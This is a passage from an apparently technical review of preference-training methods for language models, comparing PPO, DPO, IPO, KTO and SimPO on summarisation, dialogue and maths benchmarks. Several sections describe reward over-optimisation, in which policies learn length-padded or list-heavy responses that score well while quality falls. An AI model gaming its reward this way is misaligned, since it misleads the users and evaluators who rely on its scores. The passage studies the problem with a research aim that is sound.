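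Both results match the prediction, but each change to the task did more than remove the gap between judging and writing. Two-word summaries leave little room for variation, and the team sampled them at a temperature of 0.1, which reduces variation further, so many of the 25 summaries of a post were probably identical. The top and bottom summaries would then often be nearly the same, leaving online training with nothing to learn from. GPT-4o also labelled the pairs in this test, whereas people labelled them in the main experiment. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been inaccurate because it never saw the reference for a new post. Online training guided by an inaccurate reward model should fail even if judging is easier in principle.

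The theory is also hard to refute with more data. It predicts that the online advantage will vanish once the dataset is large enough, yet the advantage hardly changed as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that TL;DR contains far too few pairs to reach that point. They claim only that they found less evidence against this theory than against the others, which seems fair.

If the explanation holds, online methods should have a larger advantage than on TL;DR when responses are long but easy to check. Programming fits this prediction, since running a test case is much easier than writing a program that passes it, and PPO had a large lead there. Swamy and colleagues also expect a wider gap in multi-turn conversations and agentic tasks, but they tested neither. Their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters.

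The model may matter as much as the task. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* studies a related problem, in which a student model learns by copying an expert rather than from preferences. When the student was capable of representing the expert's behaviour, offline training was enough to match the expert on reasoning tasks and on Countdown, a number puzzle. The paper proves that offline training is fundamentally limited when the student cannot represent the expert. It is an open question whether the same holds for preference learning. If it does, online training could have an advantage on a task with one model and none on the same task with another.

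### Differences in how well training worked

Some apparent differences between tasks may arise only because one training run went better than another. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B on HH and on OpenAssistant, another dialogue dataset. They used PPO throughout and varied the objective, the strength of the KL penalty and the source of the preference estimates. They relabelled all the pairs and judged the results with a model trained for the purpose, so they knew the true preferences.

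No objective won consistently on either dataset. On HH, standard RLHF beat the starting model 70% of the time with $\beta = 0.001$, 64% with 0.01, 69% with 0.1 and 55% with 1. Training on the judge's own preferences gave lower win rates at the same values of $\beta$ (42, 55, 50 and 49%), even though it removes the errors of a learned reward model. Across all settings, a lower training loss went with a higher win rate, but the objective, $\beta$ and preference estimate showed no clear relationship with win rate.

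This is a correlation, and the losses of different objectives are not quite on the same scale. The erratic results may also reflect this PPO set-up more than HH. Poor optimisation is a less convincing explanation for the other findings. Swamy and colleagues used the same optimiser for online and offline training and repeated each run three times. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B experiment, the pairwise methods stayed ahead even on the average of each method's three best settings. But when a study trains each method once on HH and reports a lead of a few points, a lucky run is at least as plausible an explanation as any feature of dialogue.

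## Do the judges and reward scores measure quality?

Every comparison so far depends on a scoring rule, and only the sentiment test has an exact one. On TL;DR and HH, most papers use a language model such as GPT-4 to pick the better of two responses, and some use the score of a separate reward model that played no part in training. Either can give higher scores for something other than quality, such as length, and so overrate a training method that produces longer responses.

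### GPT-4 against people on TL;DR

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements of summaries with those of 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students at Stanford. Each comparison paired a summary from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting, with one from DPO, the SFT model or PPO at temperature 1. The researchers chose these three to cover a range of quality.

GPT-4 compared the summaries using two prompts. With the simple prompt, it judged which summary better covered the post's most important points. The concise prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details and is "both precise and concise".

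| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | not measured | 87% |
| Agreement between GPT-4 (concise) and a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
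| Agreement between GPT-4 (simple) and a person | 70% | 77% | 86% |

People and GPT-4 ranked the three columns in the same order with either GPT-4 prompt, but the gaps between them differed a lot. People preferred PPO's summaries to the SFT model's 57% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them 68% or 73% of the time, depending on the prompt. In Bradley-Terry terms, PPO's lead over SFT was about 0.3 with people and 0.75 or 1.0 with GPT-4, so preference training appeared more than twice as beneficial when GPT-4 judged. Inconsistent human judgements may explain part of this difference, because random errors pull a win rate towards 50%, but they cannot explain why DPO did worse with GPT-4 than with people.

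DPO beat PPO in 54% of comparisons with the judge's concise prompt and 47% with the simple one. With only 150 pairs of summaries, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie.

The 58% from people is firmer, but less firm than it would be if all 272 judgements were independent. Most pairs had two judges, whose verdicts matched 65% of the time, compared with the 51% expected if they were unrelated. The 272 judgements therefore carry about as much information as 220 independent ones. This raises the standard error from 3.0 to 3.3 points and gives a rough 95% interval of 51% to 65%. People probably did prefer DPO's summaries, but the margin could be tiny.

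Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable proxy for people because it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. However, agreement on single pairs is a poor guide to whether a win rate is right, because a consistent bias does not cancel out over many pairs as random disagreements do. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often when given the simple prompt than the concise one, but its win rate was 11 points from the human win rate with the simple prompt and 4 points with the concise one.

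Direct Preference Optimization used the concise prompt for its main results because that prompt's win rates were generally closer to people's. This was sensible, but the paper chose the prompt using the same comparisons it then cited in support. It did not check the dialogue judge against people. In one of its examples, the DPO model was asked for 7 plus 2, answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the incorrect "11", the chosen response in the HH dataset, and called it direct and accurate.

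### How length creates an apparent gain

Rafailov and colleagues tried the concise prompt because GPT-4, given the simple one, liked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A small modification of the Bradley-Terry model shows what such a taste does to a win rate. Suppose method A writes longer responses than method B, and the judge adds a bonus $\lambda$ for length:

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \sigma(q_A - q_B + \lambda)$$

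With $\lambda = 0.4$, method A wins 60% of comparisons against an equally good method. It still wins 55% if its responses are worse by 0.2.

Preference training tends to make responses much longer than those in the training data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH and TL;DR. Chosen responses in these datasets are only slightly longer than rejected ones on average (80 tokens against 76 on HH, and 38 against 35 on TL;DR), but the DPO models' responses were about twice as long as either.

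DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implied reward, $\beta h(y)$, had the same weakness. The implied reward had little or no relation to length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on responses the policy had written. Checking the implied reward on held-out pairs would therefore have missed the problem.

Park and colleagues corrected for length by subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and repeating the DPO derivation. The loss becomes

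$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big)+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

When the chosen response is the longer one, the new term accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from that pair. It learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter response. At the same $\beta$, adding the term made responses much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rates judged by GPT-4 on either dataset. If GPT-4's judgements were biased against short responses, quality may have improved.

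The correction also casts doubt on whether DPO learns as fast as it first appeared to. In 2023, DPO reached its best win rate on HH within a few hundred steps. When Park and colleagues repeated this, standard DPO peaked in the first tenth of an epoch, by which time its responses were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. With the correction, the win rate kept rising for two epochs and finished higher, with responses about half as long. Park and colleagues think the early peak came from a quick increase in length that GPT-4 rewarded. This is one comparison at one model size, but anyone who stopped both runs early could have picked the wrong method.

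*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes part of the problem to DPO's loss, which it argues is sensitive to length. Its modified loss cut output length by 10 to 40%, and the resulting models still scored better than those trained with existing methods.

PPO has the same tendency. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical questions from StackExchange (Stack), and dialogues built from HH prompts (RLCD). They sorted the outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. These within-bin gains made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer responses.

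Next they replaced the reward model with a rule that scores responses only by length, $1 - \big||y|/L - 1\big|$, where $L$ is a target number of tokens. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the new model's responses to 500 prompts with the SFT model's.

| Win rate against the SFT model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
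| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on response length did as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. The judges' preference for longer responses doesn't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won more often than the longest of eight SFT responses, even though its responses averaged 118 tokens and the SFT responses averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more.

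PPO can improve responses without lengthening them. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack preference pairs by length, PPO produced responses that were shorter than the SFT model's and beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. Balancing the WebGPT pairs in the same way left the reward model barely more accurate than chance.

Response length affects the ranking of two methods most when they lengthen responses by different amounts. In Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama experiment on HH, PPO's responses were far shorter than DPO's, so GPT-4's bias toward longer responses may have inflated DPO's lead. But correcting for length can go too far, since a very short answer may well leave out what the user needed.

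### When the score rises and quality falls

A policy trained for long enough on an imperfect reward will learn to produce bad responses that score well. True quality then falls while the measured score keeps rising, which is called *reward over-optimisation*. Stiennon and colleagues saw this on TL;DR in 2020, but measuring it in detail requires far more human judgements than most groups can collect.

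Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model to see what the policies had really gained. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

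$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. Broadly, $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ sampling and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, for example, best-of-$n$ would peak at $d = 5$, and by $d = 10$ the whole gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

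Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that a small policy might help show when to stop training a larger one, although the experiment compared only two sizes and used general instructions rather than TL;DR or HH.

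Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how far different algorithms have optimised. The 2023 sentiment experiment is largely unaffected by this problem, because its reward was exact and KL divergence was part of the objective. On TL;DR or HH, two policies may have the same KL divergence even though further optimisation would improve one and worsen the other.

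DPO can also over-optimise, although it trains no reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO on TL;DR, along with IPO and SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of $\beta$. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. When the KL constraint was loose, models did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

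Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well when GPT-4's win rate replaced the gold score. A quadratic in $d$, the form they had found for best-of-$n$, also fitted well, so the data do not show which form is better. GPT-4 is a weaker standard than a gold model, whose scores are correct by definition. But if GPT-4 is biased towards long summaries, and the policies wrote longer ones as they drifted, that bias would have made the decline look smaller than it was.

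Policy size did affect over-optimisation in these experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once with all three methods, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and little or not at all with IPO. A likely reason this differs from Gao and colleagues' result is that a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a small policy has a small reward model's errors. The smaller models' implied rewards also depended more on length. Comparing IPO and DPO after a full epoch at one billion parameters therefore partly measures how far each has gone past its peak, and their order could change in a larger model that declines less.

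The right amount of drift also depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the attainable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

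The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further drift adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. Extra data help slowly because of the logarithm. By this formula, ten times as many comparisons as the 64,832 in TL;DR would increase the largest attainable gain by only about 10%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with best-of-$n$ and with a direct reweighting of the reference model's responses, so applying it to PPO or DPO is an extrapolation.

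### Reward models that share mistakes

Averaging scores from several reward models should make them harder to exploit if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tried this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using TL;DR and the helpfulness half of HH. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned every copy five times on the preference pairs.

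The resulting 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The preference data therefore did not determine how to score the responses that matter most in training.

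Ensembles of five reward models improved best-of-$n$ sampling on TL;DR. With the largest reward models, summaries picked by a single model beat the SFT model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately.

But averaging an ensemble's scores cannot remove an error that all its members share. After reinforcement learning against the helpfulness ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. On TL;DR, the summaries' length and their overlap with the post both doubled. In each case, all the ensemble's members had learned to reward these features.

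The amount of over-optimisation that Eisenstein and colleagues measured depended on the judge. The 90% win rate came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. They also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data, and found more over-optimisation in the reinforcement learning runs. A reward model can therefore overstate a policy's quality if it learned from the same data as the reward model that guided training. This is another reason to trust the human verdicts over the reward scores in Xu and colleagues' HH experiment.

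### Why ranking accuracy is a poor substitute

Some papers test whether a trained model can pick out the chosen response in existing pairs, instead of judging new text. Two measures of this can give opposite results. *Reward accuracy* counts a pair as correct if training raised the chosen response's log-probability by more than the rejected one's, so that $h(y_w) > h(y_l)$. *Ranking accuracy* counts it as correct only if the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

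In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of several preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and a 7B model trained with DPO. Most scored below 60% on held-out pairs from common datasets, including HH. Length explains some of the low scores, because every extra token lowers a response's probability and people tend to choose the longer response. On one set of validation pairs, four models scored 40 to 42%, or 53 to 54% when adjusted for length. Perfect optimisation of the training objective would usually have given more than 90%.

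DPO's loss can fall a lot without changing which response in a pair the model is more likely to write. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −80, and training moves these to −95 and −85. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 and the pair counts as correct in reward accuracy. But the model is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that the order is right only once the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is how far the rejected response's log-probability exceeds the chosen one's under the reference model. Here $c$ is 20, so the loss would have to fall to 0.13. When they trained Pythia-2.8B on HH, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the point of lowest validation loss.

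DPO therefore seldom reverses the reference model's ranking, which is a good reason to start from a strong reference model. DPO may still improve what the model writes, because users see newly sampled responses, which rarely match either response in a preference pair. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

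Reward accuracy is also a poor substitute for win rate. In their 2024 experiments on TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between the two for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak one for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

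## Do method rankings change as models grow?

Rankings change with model size, mostly when the methods performed similarly on small models. On TL;DR, online training kept its lead over offline training from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, while smaller advantages at 1 billion disappeared. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found a larger change on mathematics problems, where the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters became the best at 7 billion. Answer format and questionable settings probably explain part of that reversal. Very little of the evidence comes from models above 34 billion parameters.

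### Pythia and Llama models on HH

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of model sizes on data close to the testbeds. Its experiments used Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion, trained on a mixture of HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the target responses in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data.

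The first comparison covered DPO, SLiC, conditional SFT and a crude offline version of PPO. Conditional SFT labels training responses as good or bad with a special token, then uses the "good" token to prompt the model at test time. The offline PPO generates no responses during training and has no reward model. It assigns a reward of +1 to every chosen response and −1 to every rejected one.

DPO and offline PPO did at least as well as the other two methods at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Up to 7 billion parameters, preference training with any of the four methods barely improved on SFT alone. Offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where it fell well behind.

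A researcher with only the smaller models would therefore have found no ranking, which is less harmful than finding a wrong one. If preference training barely changes the win rate, the methods have little room to differ. The serious mistake would have been to conclude that offline PPO with rewards of +1 or −1 is as good as DPO and then use it at 30 billion parameters. Its weaker result at that size is also uncertain, because offline PPO was unstable and sensitive to its settings, and better tuning might have improved it.

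DPO clearly improved on SFT in Xu and colleagues' experiments on HH with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so the lack of any gain up to that size is not a general rule. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expected larger gains with better base models, or with SFT data less similar to the preference data.

Model size is also confounded with model family in this study, because every model of 13 billion parameters or more was a Llama. When Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. They found no significant difference on the Pythia models, and suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before one appears. But the difference was significant on the 7-billion-parameter Llama and not on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, so parameter count alone cannot explain it. Something else about the Llama models, perhaps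 their pretraining, must have contributed.

KTO's lead also depended on skipping SFT. Without that stage, DPO models produced rambling responses and whole made-up conversations, while KTO models kept responses at about their usual length. After SFT, KTO and DPO were competitive with each other at every size.

The choice of learning rate could also affect the rankings. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default rate for every method in most of their experiments, but they advise setting KTO's rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's and using higher rates for larger models. A single rate may suit one method at 3 billion parameters and another at 30 billion. The ranking could then change with model size even if the methods' best achievable results ranked the same at both sizes.

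### When RLHF hurts small models and helps large ones

Model size can change whether preference training helps. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF on HH lowered small models' benchmark scores but raised those of larger ones. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved only when the prompt had no worked examples, and scored about the same as before when it did. RLHF also improved the large models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the improvement grew with size.

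Part of this may come from the data. According to Bai and colleagues, people gave their feedback on responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the comparisons resembled what large models would write. A small model trained on HH learns from text unlike its own, which is a particular problem for offline methods. Results on HH may therefore understate what offline methods can do for small models, although nobody in these studies tested this directly. The multiple-choice questions also listed the possible answers, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones, so some of the sudden improvements with size are arguably misleading.

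Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted more in small models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, a preference model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion parameters lost 1.5%.

One of their results suggests that some quantities may carry over rather well. For much of RLHF training, the reward rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence:

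$$r \approx r_0 + c\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward before training and $c$ is the slope. Bai and colleagues note that if the lines for different model sizes are parallel, a small model is enough to measure $c$. Suppose a small model starts at a reward of 0 and reaches 2 when $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 4, so that $c$ is 0.5. A larger model that starts at 1 should then reach 3 at the same $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. This calculation would predict the reward model's score for one algorithm, but not which of two algorithms does better or whether people would agree with the reward model.

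### TL;DR at several sizes

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of model size more cleanly by keeping both the task and the model family fixed. They started from Huang and colleagues' SFT models for TL;DR, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a reward model both in place of the human labeller and to evaluate the results.

They asked how to learn from as few labels as possible. Ordinary online training samples two summaries from the current policy and asks the labeller to choose. Active methods select pairs more carefully. APL uses the gap between the two summaries' implied rewards, and XPO adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages exploration. Their own method, SEA, trains several reward models and looks for pairs where the models' predictions of the preferred summary differ.

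Online training beat offline training at all three sizes, whether the method was DPO, IPO or SLiC. Rankings among the online methods were less consistent. At one billion parameters, APL needed far fewer labels than ordinary online DPO, but at 6.9 billion the two performed almost the same. XPO did slightly better than ordinary online DPO at one billion and worse at the larger sizes. SEA stayed ahead at every size, though as usual the team was testing its own method against baselines it had reimplemented.

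The one-billion-parameter runs suggested that APL would save a lot of labelling, but at 6.9 billion parameters it saved almost none. Choosing APL based on the smaller runs would have done little harm, since it roughly tied with the simpler method at the larger size. One-billion-parameter results are somewhat suspect anyway, because Rafailov and colleagues found that Pythia models of that size over-optimised almost immediately on TL;DR.

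Changing the labeller could also change the ranking. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences in place of the reward model, APL learned quickly at first, but ordinary online DPO eventually overtook it.

Tang and colleagues also varied the size of the policy in their comparison of online and offline IPO, from 770 million parameters to 3 and 11 billion. At each size, they took a near-best result for each method and divided the offline result by the online one. The offline method slowly got closer to the online one as the policy grew, but they could not tell whether the gap would close. They had to shorten training and use smaller batches for the larger models, which may have affected the trend.

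On two of the three tasks, the gap between online and offline training shrank much faster with policy size when the offline method trained on a shuffled record of the online policy's responses. For a large policy, then, most of the benefit of online training may come from having the right responses in the dataset, while for a small one the order of those responses also seems to matter. The ranking stayed the same over this range of sizes, though the reason for it may differ between small and large policies.

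### From last to first on grade-school mathematics

Li's study is the most direct test of whether rankings hold as models grow. It consists of about 240 training runs in a single codebase, all starting from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models and using training problems from GSM8K. SFT trained the models to imitate the dataset's solutions, while the preference methods trained them on pairs they had generated themselves. The table gives the percentage of 1,319 test problems each model answered correctly.

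| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

At 1.5 billion parameters the order was SFT, IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO. At 7 billion it was SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, SFT. The squared differences in rank add up to 38, so Spearman's correlation is

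$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 38}{5 \times 24} = -0.9$$

Only 5 of the 120 possible orders of five methods give a correlation this low, so a random order would produce one about 4% of the time. On these scores, using a 1.5-billion-parameter test to choose a method at 7 billion would have been worse than choosing at random.

Li also tested online reinforcement learning at the two smallest sizes, using a version of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Like RLOO, GRPO samples several answers to a problem and compares each one's reward with those of the others. It scored 32.5% with the smallest model, slightly below DPO, but beat every other method at 1.5 billion parameters, with 58.0%. Li attributes this to the larger model solving enough problems for its own correct answers to be useful training data. This is plausible, and it fits Xu and colleagues' programming results, where PPO's gain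 over SFT grew from nothing at 7 billion parameters to almost six points at 34 billion. Li ran no online method at 3 or 7 billion, so we don't know whether GRPO's lead would have lasted.

### How much of the reversal is answer format?

The scores in the table come from a strict rule, which accepts an answer only if it follows the marker that GSM8K's own solutions use. Li also reports a lenient score that does not require the marker. At 7 billion parameters the two rules disagree about the winner:

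| Method, 7B | Strict (%) | Lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

SimPO's lead over SFT falls from 9.4 points to 0.7, and DPO takes first place. The ranking at 1.5 billion parameters is the same under both rules, so the correlation between the rankings at the two sizes rises from −0.9 to −0.3.

Li concludes that SimPO is exceptionally good at formatting its answers, and that format causes the reversal. But a strict rule would not normally accept more answers than a lenient one. This probably happened because the lenient rule takes the last number in the output, so a model that answers correctly and then keeps writing can be marked wrong. If so, the lenient score undercounts SimPO's correct answers. Taking the higher of each method's two scores puts SimPO 5.5 points ahead of SFT and less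 than a point ahead of DPO.

SFT therefore falls from first place to last under both scoring rules, but whether SimPO rises from last to first depends on which rule is used. SFT may have fallen because it trained on different data. The 7-billion-parameter model could already solve three-quarters of the problems, so it may have had little to learn from the dataset's written solutions and more to learn from comparing its own attempts.

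Format distorts the 3-billion-parameter results far more. The starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one. After training, the lenient scores were only 41 to 44%, so training made the model worse at giving the right answer in any form. Li estimates that model size makes a difference of about 50 points, far more than the choice of method, but much of the jump between 3 and 7 billion parameters comes from models starting to use the marker.

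### Settings and random variation

Li chose SimPO's settings badly, at least by the standards of the paper that introduced it. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, SimPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - \gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ is a target margin. The loss reaches this margin when $\Delta = \gamma/\beta$. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used values of $\beta$ from 2.0 to 2.5 and of $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 1.6, which put the target $\Delta$ between 0.12 and 0.8. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so the target is 5. The tokens of the chosen response would have to be, on average, about 150 times as probable as those of the rejected one.

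With these settings, the loss also gives difficult pairs almost no extra weight. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$. With Meng and colleagues' settings for one of their Llama models ($\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$), the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 as $\Delta$ rises from 0 to 1. With Li's settings, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, so the loss keeps pushing apart the two responses in pairs that the model has already learned. The 2023 paper found that removing the weights from DPO could make a model degenerate, and something similar may have happened to SimPO here.

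Other work supports a much larger $\beta$. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends 1.0 to 1.5, with $\gamma$ around 1.2, and *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) describes SimPO's results as highly sensitive to $\beta$. Li also used batches of 8 pairs and three passes through the data, whereas Meng and colleagues found that batches of 128 and a single pass generally worked best. SimPO got the highest strict score at 7 billion parameters with the same settings, so they do not explain the whole reversal. But they may be why SimPO came last with the small models, so tuning them might have made its rise in the rankings smaller.

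Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, but trained the other models in the main comparison in full. To check whether this mattered, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways with three of the methods. The two scores differed by no more than 2 points for SFT and for DPO, and SimPO scored 6.9% both times. LoRA is therefore probably not the cause of the reversal, although Li did not have the hardware to confirm this by training the 7-billion-parameter model in full.

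Random variation is a bigger worry. Li found that the training code had ignored the random seed when ordering the data, so most runs that were meant to differ were identical. After fixing this, Li repeated the runs at 1.5 billion parameters with three working seeds. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% in the original run to an average of 38.7%, and DPO's fell from 51.2% to 49.1%. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

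The 7-billion-parameter results still come from the faulty version, which is why Li reports a standard deviation of zero for several of them. At that size, methods next to each other in the ranking are less than 4 points apart, which is smaller than the correction to SimPO's score at 1.5 billion. The 9.4-point gap between SimPO and SFT is less likely to be due to chance, but the order of DPO, IPO and KTO could easily change with another seed.

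Results from other studies suggest that model size does not determine the ranking. In Li's experiments at 7 billion parameters, DPO beat KTO on GSM8K by almost 4 points. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a Mistral model of the same size on UltraFeedback, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K and DPO scored 40.0%. Meng and colleagues tested many preference methods after similar general training and found that GSM8K was the most volatile of their benchmarks. Nearly every method lowered the GSM8K score in at least one set-up.

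Li advises developers to test methods at the size they intend to use, which is sensible whatever caused this reversal. The advice to prefer SimPO from 7 billion parameters upwards is much less well supported, because it rests on one model family, one kind of problem and a scoring rule that favours SimPO.

### Twenty losses at 1.5 billion parameters

In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. Because some of the 19 comparisons could look significant by chance, Li required a $p$-value below $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$. No alternative was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

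Li concludes that changing the loss function is hardly worth the effort, but the experiment could detect only large improvements. DPO averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. If another loss varies as much, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.3^2 + 2.3^2}{5}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

With so few seeds, a difference must be about 4.3 standard errors, or more than 6 points, to pass Li's threshold. Li's statement that five seeds are enough to detect a one-point gain therefore cannot be right. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points ($p = 0.013$) and DPOP, another variant, beat it by 3.9, but neither passed the test. These results neither establish nor rule out a real gain of that size, which developers would be glad to have.

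Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses finished with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds, which suggests that the fault in the code was still there. Yet the accuracy of every method varies between seeds, and Li does not explain how both can be true. If the five runs were not independent, the $p$-values mean little.

The experiment is still useful evidence against large gains from a new loss with untuned settings, but it is weaker evidence about larger models. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, for instance, pairwise methods clearly outperformed pointwise ones only when the Llama model grew from 3 to 8 billion parameters.

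### A reordering within half a point

Li reports that rankings also changed between tasks. On GSM8K, the scores of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters (SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and GRPO) spanned 19.3 points. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the same models scored between 26.5 and 27.0%, a span of 0.54 points. SimPO rose from fifth on GSM8K to second on MATH, while GRPO fell from first to fourth, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.

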